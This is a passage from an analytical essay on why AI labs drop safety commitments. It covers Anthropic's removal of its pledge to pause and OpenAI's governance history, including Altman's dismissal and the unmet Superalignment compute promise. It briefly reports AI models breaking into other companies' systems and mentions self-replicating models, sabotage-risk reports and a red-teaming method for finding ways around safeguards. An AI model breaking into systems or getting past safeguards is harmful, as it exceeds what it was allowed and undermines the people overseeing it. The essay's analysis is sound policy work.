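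Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, thought she had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. In his view, managers had overruled the engineers who best understood the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued that night against launching, also held the managers responsible. Gradual drift better explains why the shuttle kept flying through 1985 than why Thiokol reversed its advice in a few hours, after its engineers had objected openly.

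The events of that evening provide evidence for both sides. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was under the same pressure as his colleagues but refused to sign the recommendation to launch. He was free to refuse, but he could not stop the launch, which went ahead after another manager signed.

AI safety policies have also changed in small steps, often with a technical reason for each one. If Vaughan's explanation applies, staff will have judged each new model against the last one they released rather than against the original threshold, and nobody may remember deciding to accept more risk. Internal records could show which comparison they made. But an organizational explanation shouldn't excuse everyone, because someone still has to approve each amendment, usually a small group of people whose names are known.

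### From these studies to a few founder-led labs

The effect sizes from these experiments, such as a shift of 0.086 standard deviations in an online game, can't be converted into the probability that a lab will abandon a pledge. Unlike the participants, lab leaders have months to decide, expert advice, far more at stake and a public reputation to protect. Some of these differences should make them more careful and others less. The experimenters also randomly assigned people to compete, so the results don't reflect what kind of person chooses competition, whereas the people who run frontier labs chose to compete.

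The effect on the average person also matters less in a small market. If the danger comes from the least careful lab, a commitment can fail to protect the public even if competition doesn't change most leaders' values. The calculation with five sellers of a mouse illustrates this, but the argument is weaker when the potential sellers are few and know one another, as the heads of the labs do.

The mechanisms found in these studies probably apply to AI labs better than the numbers do. A lab may lose customers to a more permissive rival, run short of money, copy a competitor's risky release or gradually get used to a danger. Each leaves different evidence. Copying requires that the lab's leaders knew what the rival had done. Financial pressure should ease after a lab raises a large sum, so if the lab keeps dropping safety commitments, lack of money becomes a poor explanation.

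The research on leaders is the hardest to apply, because founders differ from hired chief executives. Hired chief executives take over companies that other people built, which limits how much they can change. Founders choose the first employees, the legal structure and often the directors, and some keep formal control for decades. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he resembles the autocrats in Jones and Olken's research more than the democrats.

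Founders also rarely move between labs, so nobody can follow them from firm to firm as Bertrand and Schoar tracked managers. Those who do leave often do so after a quarrel about the lab's direction, which makes their departure a poor natural experiment. Even a sudden death would give an incomplete answer, because the successor would inherit the founder's staff, contracts and culture. The lab might behave much the same for years because the founder had so much influence on it.

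## Stated reasons: Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

Anthropic explained at unusual length why it dropped its pledge to pause. It argued for the change in the new policy, its chief science officer gave an interview to TIME, and the employee who led the rewrite answered objections in public. These explanations don't fully agree, and outsiders can compare them with what the company knew, earned and did at the time.

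### The pledge from 2023 to 2025

The 2023 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own rules for securing and releasing a model. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but couldn't yet follow the rules for that model's level. Failing the security rules alone could require a pause. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, so that its models wouldn't get ahead of the rules.

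The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company loosened this scheme. Before version 2.0, released in October 2024, a model able to survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have required stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, such a model would only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought those abilities were dangerous enough at the level it had first considered. In March 2025, with version 2.1, the company dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, saying that doing so would add "unnecessary complexity".

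To use the broader escape clause in version 2.0, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

The May 2025 amendment on insiders came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 standard. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may weaken its rules when they are about to become burdensome, or it may find mistakes in a rule only when the rule is about to apply, because nobody examines it closely before then.

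### What version 3.0 removed and added

Besides the pledge to pause, Anthropic dropped its plan for increasingly strict safety levels for future models, though it kept its existing ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund note that it moved the next security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped the requirement to produce an "affirmative case" that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

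In return, Anthropic promised Risk Reports on its public models and its more dangerous internal ones. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals already impose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

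The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that would find ways around its safeguards as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A lab can therefore meet a goal that isn't binding, though Anthropic chose one it thought achievable and judged the result itself.

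Williams and Freund see Anthropic's new starting point as an important change. The old policy began with strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless. Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule requires it. This is a statement of intent, which leaders can ignore without breaking the policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company announced a plan, included in its new roadmap, for a policy framework on how fast AI research should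 go.

### When Anthropic must still wait for its rivals, or for itself

Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic's competitor clause, describes three situations and what Anthropic must do in each. In two of them, the duty depends on "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
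|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
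| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the situation people worry about most, a close race in which at least one lab is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation, or when it can't tell how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are. It expects such uncertainty to be common.

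The duty of a leader with a large advantage fits the game theory fairly well, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leading team can be more cautious the further ahead it is. The problem arises when two labs are level. If both had adopted the old policy, each would have held back by default, and neither would have given the other a reason to stop holding back. If both adopt the new one, each goes ahead until it has strong evidence that the other is safe. In an assurance game, the two labs could therefore settle on restraint under the old policy but keep racing under the new one.

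Anthropic answers that it will demonstrate its safety measures in a way that rivals can verify, which would give them the evidence they need. If they did the same, the clause could help prevent a race to the bottom. But this depends on an effort that no one is obliged to make. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the clause as a signal of Anthropic's intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem.

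### Three explanations from one company

In the policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to the industry-wide recommendations.

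Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks that Futurism repeated, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also said that this wasn't "any kind of U-turn". According to Mowshowitz, Kaplan said that if Anthropic stopped when its own work added no risk, it would probably lose its relevance.

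Kaplan's main claim was that a pause would do no good, which is different from saying that Anthropic couldn't afford one. A lab with unlimited money could make the same argument. Many readers nonetheless took his statement as an admission that competition had forced Anthropic to drop the pledge, and the Wall Street Journal reported it that way. His argument is the replacement excuse, that if Anthropic stopped, other labs would build the same models anyway. It is weakest when Anthropic is the first to build a certain kind of model, because no other lab has built one yet.

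Karnofsky's defence is about the design of the policy. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and he wasn't at Anthropic when it made its original promises. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He wanted the policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

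By his account, the pledge did some good while its requirements were ambitious but achievable. Making Anthropic's models hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons took work by many teams with other priorities. They had to build filters into the products and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and cloud companies that sold the models had to run the same filters. The policy gave all of them a reason to cooperate.

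But readers generally understood that the higher levels would require protection against thieves working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without a pause that might last years, or security strict enough to slow the company just as much, and he thought such a pause would be wrong for Anthropic. Its staff therefore had an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the threshold, a problem that Williams and Freund also take seriously.

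He adds that nobody could say in advance where the line should be. A pledge to stop there assumes that people will recognize the line when they reach it. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

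A law that made every rival stop at the same threshold would have removed Kaplan's objection to the pledge. It would not have resolved Karnofsky's complaints about vague thresholds and biased judgments, since a government would also have trouble telling where the threshold lies. But his objection to the pause itself depends heavily on other companies. He expects that if Anthropic stopped alone, people would think it alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also says things might be different if there were strong political support for slowing AI down.

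Anthropic's official reasons combine a claim about competition with a changed view of what makes a good policy. Rewording the policy might have addressed Karnofsky's complaints about the thresholds while keeping the promise to pause. Williams and Freund also suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing its most capable models. Competition doesn't explain well why Anthropic left those out.

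### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change before having to act on it, but still thinks the company broke promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also thinks so. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

The best-known example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the policy changed, he said he had been describing where the lines were and hadn't claimed that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz doesn't accept this, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would pause, and describing lines that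 the company can move at any time doesn't answer that question.

Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks people have taken Hubinger's remark out of context, but he accepts much of the broader criticism. He admits that the company and many of its staff made the pledge sound much more ironclad than it turned out to be, and he includes himself among those who showed poor judgment. He also says the early versions were full of ambiguities, and that nobody had settled what a "commitment" meant in a document everyone expected to change.

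Karnofsky questions how many people made important decisions because of the pledge, and says he has seen few specific examples. It is fair to ask for evidence, although conversations at parties and job interviews rarely leave any. Thomas agrees that talk about the RSP played some role in recruiting people who worried about AI.

The critics disagree about what Anthropic should have done. Habryka would like the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, though not because of the RSP. He calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right, as long as people hold Anthropic responsible for having made the promise. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They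 prefer the last because the escape clause would have tempted the company to claim its contribution to the danger was small.

This dispute affects how we explain the pledge's removal as well as whom we blame for it. If the people who wrote the pledge meant it, something later changed their minds or their circumstances. If they never expected to pause, competition can't have made them abandon an intention they didn't have. Karnofsky seems to have held his view from the start, and even Habryka calls him consistent on this point. Others at the company evidently believed something stronger, or at least said they did.

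Some outsiders had predicted the result. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalls that employees once reassured him that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, then pointed to the RSP instead after it did. He and others had warned for years that competition would weaken such promises. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, but this one supports the competition explanation less than it seems to, because someone who thought Anthropic's leaders had never meant the pledge would have predicted the same thing.

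### Was Anthropic under pressure in February 2026?

Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It kept that sentence in July. Anthropic was therefore preparing for pressure it expected, and didn't claim that any particular rival had forced it to act.

Firms often act before a threat arrives, so this doesn't refute the competition explanation. But the old escape clause already applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold without proper safeguards. The rewrite mainly freed Anthropic to go ahead in other cases, such as when it reached a threshold first and no careless rival was close. Competition explains least in those cases. Appendix A does restrain Anthropic if it has a clear lead, but only at a much higher level of capability and with clear evidence of that lead.

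Lack of money doesn't explain the decision well either. On February 12, twelve days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and reported annualized revenue of $14 billion. With those finances, it could have survived a pause of several weeks, and in November 2026, after its stock-market listing, it chose to delay its next training run by six weeks. But investors had paid for growth, and in a pause of several years Anthropic might have lost its place at the frontier well before it ran out of cash.

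How soon the old pledge would have caused such a pause depends on the threshold. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the first threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to write the affirmative case on misalignment, but not to pause, and it was already publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The most burdensome requirements came with the higher thresholds, which its leaders thought its models might reach within two years.

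The pledge was therefore not about to force a pause in February. Anthropic gave it up while it was still fairly easy to keep but was likely to become very hard to keep. A leader who feared losing the race would do that, and so would one who had decided that pausing was a bad idea and wanted to be honest about it before the pledge required a pause.

The history of the draft suggests that the change developed gradually rather than in response to a sudden shock. Kaplan, who explained the change to TIME, had been Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024, one of the two posts responsible for proposing it. Thomas says that many employees could already follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated for at least three months. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved version 3.0 only shortly before publication.

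Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. The company may have dropped the pledge partly because he took charge of the policy and had never believed in unilateral pauses. But Anthropic's leaders chose him knowing his views, and studies of chief executives suggest that organizations often settle on a direction and then find someone to carry it out. That same month, DeepSeek released its R1 model and a US government hostile to AI regulation took office, so it is hard to separate his effect from that of the changing market and politics.

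### The model Anthropic held back in 2022

According to Briefly's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release a powerful model because of the risks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic didn't offer its own chatbot, Claude, to the public until March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

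Amodei ran Anthropic in both 2022 and 2026, and Kaplan was one of its founders. In 2022 the company had little revenue and no mass market to defend, but four years later it had billions in revenue and several strong rivals. If the same leaders held back when commercial pressure was low but refused to promise restraint once it was high, competition looks like the reason for the change.

However, the two decisions differed enough that a leader with unchanged values could reasonably have made both. In 2022 Anthropic delayed one release, and no published policy required it to. The promise it withdrew in 2026 also covered training and could have applied for years. The 2022 delay might also have prevented a race from starting, while a pause in 2026 would have taken place during one.

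Experience may also have changed those leaders' beliefs. They had held back a model, and another company took the market a few months later. Anyone might conclude from this that waiting alone achieves nothing. If they did, competition affected the decision by changing their beliefs, as well as through the money at stake in 2026. The account of their motives in 2022 also depends mostly on what people at Anthropic have said since.

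### The Pentagon dispute

In the week it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions on military use of its models. The US Department of Defense wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, three days after version 3.0 took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

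Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

This comparison keeps more things fixed than the one with 2022, because the company, its leaders and the market stayed the same over the few days involved. The government's ultimatum also can't have caused the change to the RSP, since drafts had been circulating for months. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for what it believed in.

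The refusal suggests that Anthropic's leaders don't always give in when a rival would do what they won't. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours, on terms that it said included similar protections. Anthropic had good reason to expect that the department would find another supplier, and could have argued that refusing wouldn't help anyone, but it still refused.

But keeping the two promises put different things at risk. The department's contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of the annual revenue Anthropic had just reported. The supply-chain label could have cost far more, and the leaders couldn't know how much when they refused, but they could keep training new models without the military's business. Some customers and researchers also admired them for refusing, whereas Karnofsky expected that pausing alone would make the company look foolish.

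Anthropic's leaders therefore had enough discretion to keep a promise even when doing so cost them money and made them a powerful enemy. We can't tell from the dispute whether they would also have accepted losing their place at the frontier. They may value that place more than revenue, because they believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front. If so, the pledge to pause was the one promise they had a reason to drop under their own view of how to do good, and leaders with a different view might have kept it.

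Mowshowitz concludes from the same week's events that there is more hope in a lab taking a particular stand today than in a lab promising to take one later. Leaders who make such a promise have to guess how much they will have to give up to keep it, and they can change it before they find out.

### How much a company's own explanation is worth

A company that blames competition for an unpopular decision makes the decision look forced, so nobody inside the company has to defend wanting it. Employees who joined because of its concern for safety can believe that its values are unchanged. Admitting that the leaders preferred faster growth to keeping their word would be embarrassing. A lab would probably blame competition whether or not that was the real reason, so its explanation is weak evidence of why it dropped a commitment.

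Psychologists have studied whether people make excuses of this kind. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies and found almost no overall tendency for people to explain their own behavior by their circumstances and other people's behavior by their character, though textbooks had taught for decades that they do. The average effects ranged from −0.016 to 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he measured them.

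Malle did find a pattern when he separated good events from bad ones. People tended to explain their own part in bad events by circumstances and other people's part by character. For good events, they did the reverse. Malle thought this might reflect a self-serving tendency. His results therefore justify some extra caution when someone blames circumstances for a decision that others condemn, but not distrust of everything people say about their own motives.

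Anthropic's statements fit the pattern. The company attributed the removal of its pledge to what rivals and governments were doing. But in November 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that it had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and he credited those sacrifices to Anthropic's own choices. Both explanations could be true even if they are self-serving. Malle's studies also concern individuals, mostly in ordinary situations, while several people with different interests usually shape a company's public statement.

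Explanations that make the speaker look worse deserve more weight. Thomas gained nothing obvious by admitting that he had oversold the pledge. Karnofsky blamed a design he had helped invent, which is more credible than blaming rivals, but calling the pledge a design error also makes dropping it easier to justify. He has a personal interest too, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

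Statements made before the decision are even better evidence. In 2023, METR suggested in its first description of these policies that a company might need an exception to its commitments if careless rivals were rushing ahead. Karnofsky made the same point in his own writing before he joined Anthropic full-time. He can't have invented that worry in 2026 to justify the change, although he could have been wrong about how much a pause would achieve.

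If Anthropic dropped the pledge because only joint restraint works, it should have been pressing hard for rules that bind everyone. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that a company forced to abandon something vital for human survival ought to be shouting about it, and that Amodei had instead spent years playing down the possibility of a pause. Williams and Freund said more mildly that Anthropic had done less on regulation than its own reasoning called for.

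By November, Amodei was doing more of what the collective-action argument required. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organizations, and for risk assessments that cover the models labs use internally. This makes it more believable that the argument reflected his thinking by then. It is weaker evidence of what he thought in February, because several AI models had broken into other companies' systems in the meantime, and those incidents could have changed his mind.

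## Court testimony and insider accounts: OpenAI from 2017 to 2026

Outsiders know more about how OpenAI made its decisions than about how Anthropic did, because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company. OpenAI itself has never explained its decisions as fully as Anthropic explained the end of its pledge to pause. Musk gave the young organization about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit he had funded. The case, Musk v. Altman, brought out private emails, a personal journal and three weeks of testimony. Most of the other evidence comes from journalists and former employees.

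### The 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders saw that legal form partly as a safety measure. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails during the lawsuit. In one from November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

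By mid-2017 the founders thought a nonprofit would have too little money. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk in June that the minimum size of a competitive lab's computer cluster had recently grown by a factor of 10 to 100. In July he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for human-level AI might eventually cost up to $10 billion.

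Musk agreed that the nonprofit might no longer be the right form. When OpenAI's software beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches that August, he called the win the "triggering event" for the next step. The founders then spent six weeks arguing about control. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. He proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his share of the votes to shrink quickly as new directors joined.

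On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that these terms could give one man absolute control over human-level AI. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AI was his main motive. They admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because they had let the hope of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. Nine minutes later Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay.

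The table lists the main options the founders considered. Some details come from OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to one of Musk's court filings.

| Option | What it offered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A for-profit company under Musk | Musk's money and reputation | Brockman and Sutskever rejected his terms in September 2017 |
| A merger with Tesla | A budget of $1 billion at once, and more later | OpenAI's team didn't want to work at Tesla |
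| A nonprofit living on donations | No investors to satisfy | The founders tried it for some months and doubted it could raise billions |
| Selling a new digital currency | $10 billion | Both sides had gone off the idea by the end of January 2018 |
| A for-profit company without Musk in control | Money from investors | OpenAI announced one in March 2019 |

Nearly every option was a way to raise more money for computing power. Four men who no longer trusted one another agreed that OpenAI needed the money, which is good evidence that competition with Google was a real constraint. In December 2018, Musk estimated that OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change. He had left by then and had nothing to gain from arguing for outside investors. When he founded his own lab, xAI, in 2023, he also made it a for-profit company.

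But the shortage was still only a forecast. Sutskever's 5,000 chips would have cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the following year, together less than half of what Musk gave in total. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't speed it up at that point. In December 2018, three months before the for-profit company appeared, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

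The forecast proved right for a lab that wanted to lead the field. In his July email, Sutskever assumed that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year. A group content to study safety on smaller models would have needed far less money, so OpenAI needed billions partly because its founders had chosen to lead.

### Greg Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes throughout these talks, and Musk's lawyers obtained them. On November 6, 2017, he ranked three options. His first choice was a "b-corp" (a company with a public purpose written into its charter) with a suitable control structure. His second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was to quit with Sutskever and start something else.

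This ranking comes unusually close to answering the counterfactual question. If lack of funding had been his only reason for wanting a company, a well-funded nonprofit should have suited him just as well. He seems to have had other reasons, and one may have been personal wealth. In another 2017 entry he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) recounts that he called becoming a billionaire a secondary motive but said that it "definitely mattered".

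The others wanted different things. According to Brockman's notes, Sutskever only somewhat preferred a company and could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman said he cared most about getting the best work out of Brockman and Sutskever, and that if the nonprofit would make them unhappy, they should work out the b-corp. Keeping key staff is part of competing with Google, but here it meant giving two particular people what they wanted, and others in their place might have wanted something else.

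The founders cared about control as well as money. 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* cites an entry in which Brockman worried that Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". Market pressure can't explain the fight over who would be in charge, because Google would have been just as far ahead whoever won.

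OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever's preference for a company was no secret, and that they would have stayed in the nonprofit if it could have raised enough. Brockman's second-ranked option supports this. But he also wrote that he could not call himself committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". Yet in January 2018 he emailed Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit.

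In the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and he wanted it to tell others this. OpenAI's 2018 pledge to step aside for a safety-conscious rival was in the same spirit, but the competitor clause in its 2025 framework reflects a very different attitude to rivals. Brockman was a founder and senior leader throughout, so changes in leadership can't fully explain the difference.

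### From capped profit to ordinary shares

As a compromise, the 2019 company capped investors' returns and stayed under the nonprofit's control. Altman later told Musk that its board could also cancel all equity if safety required it. In 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation that has ordinary shares. The nonprofit still controls the corporation but owns only part of it.

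Investors pressed for the second change. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut its 2025 investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. But OpenAI had raised a great deal under the cap, including $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023. Competition therefore explains why OpenAI took outside capital better than it explains the exact terms, which its leaders negotiated and its board approved.

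### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, but he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, and the nonprofit structure existed so they could use such power without asking investors.

Helen Toner, then a director, testified that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns to her. According to Fortune (2026), she described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause. Tasha McCauley, another director, spoke of lies, complaints from senior staff and "repeated crisis events". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI was built to withstand investors. But that structure worked only if the leadership kept the board informed, and she said the directors seriously doubted that they could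 trust what Altman told them.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman didn't tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, and that he misled a director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's safety policy. Altman's 2015 plan for the bylaws had relied on the board to decide whether to release dangerous technology. ChatGPT may not have been the kind of technology he had in mind, but the board couldn't judge whether to release it without knowing about the launch.

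Competition did not require the conduct that led to the dismissal. Even a chief executive who is in a hurry and resents a slow board has time to email the directors about a launch. If the directors described the conduct accurately, it is good evidence for individual choice.

It is weaker evidence about safety. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. In March 2024, the company said the review had found a breakdown of trust, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal. People still argue about that review. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes press reports in which some board members said that questions about the report's integrity could require another investigation.

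Altman's return is harder to attribute to one person. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman had no direct stake in the company. He returned because other people wanted him back, and not only for money. Many employees admired him or thought the board had behaved badly.

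Loyalty, shares and Microsoft's offer all gave staff reason to threaten to leave that week, so nobody can say what effect each would have had alone. But the threat worked only because a rich company was ready to provide jobs and computing power, and in that sense competition for staff made the board's legal power nearly useless. Researchers at a lab without such an offer could have protested, but they could hardly have moved the whole project elsewhere within days.

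Microsoft and the staff needed OpenAI to carry on, but they didn't need Altman in particular to run it. Another chief executive might have satisfied them if the board had prepared for the change. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, and they might have kept more support if they had set out their evidence on the first day. They also had at least one other plan, since Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that they had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis.

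The longer-term effect was on who ran OpenAI. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. This was a form of selection, since the company continued without the people who had tried to restrain its chief executive. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that by the time of the trial, the nonprofit and the business had the same directors except for one, and calls it unlikely that the nonprofit's board would ever overrule the business's.

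### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new research group, the Superalignment team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all said the team never came close to getting that much.

One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the last. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so it never had to say which.

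Whatever the schedule, the promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 500 later, the team's 20 units would be 4% of the later total. The burden was heaviest at the start, when chips were scarce, and would have become lighter as OpenAI grew. A leader who thought 20 units too many in the first year could have announced a slower schedule, but OpenAI never did so publicly.

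The team of about 25 had a regular budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and could ask for more chips between reviews. Kahn's sources say that the leadership routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

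Murati's involvement makes it harder to blame everything on Altman's character. She and directors who cared a great deal about safety later testified about his dishonesty, yet Kahn's sources name her among the people who turned down the safety team's requests for chips. Several executives with different views of Altman apparently thought other uses of the chips were more important. That suggests the whole company was under pressure, or at least that its senior people shared priorities.

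Five of Kahn's sources, however, said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped leading the team and it lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips. One said the problem had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, internal politics mattered, because the team would have fared better in the same market if Sutskever had still been leading it. But outside pressure was also rising that winter, as Google announced its first Gemini model in December.

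Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. According to Kahn's account of the reply, they didn't claim to have kept the promise.

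Their preference for testing current models may have reflected a sincere change of belief about which research is useful. It was also convenient, because testing helps with the next product as well as with safety. But if they had come to doubt the team's research, they could have moved the promised chips to other safety work and said so.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticize the company or even acknowledge the ban. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned. Employees heard that they would also lose it if they refused to sign. Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, the week Leike resigned.

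Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was already correcting its paperwork. On May 22 Vox reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power over vested equity. The next day the company released former employees from the ban. Altman may have signed the papers without reading them closely, but someone at OpenAI must have chosen these terms, and others must have presented them to departing employees.

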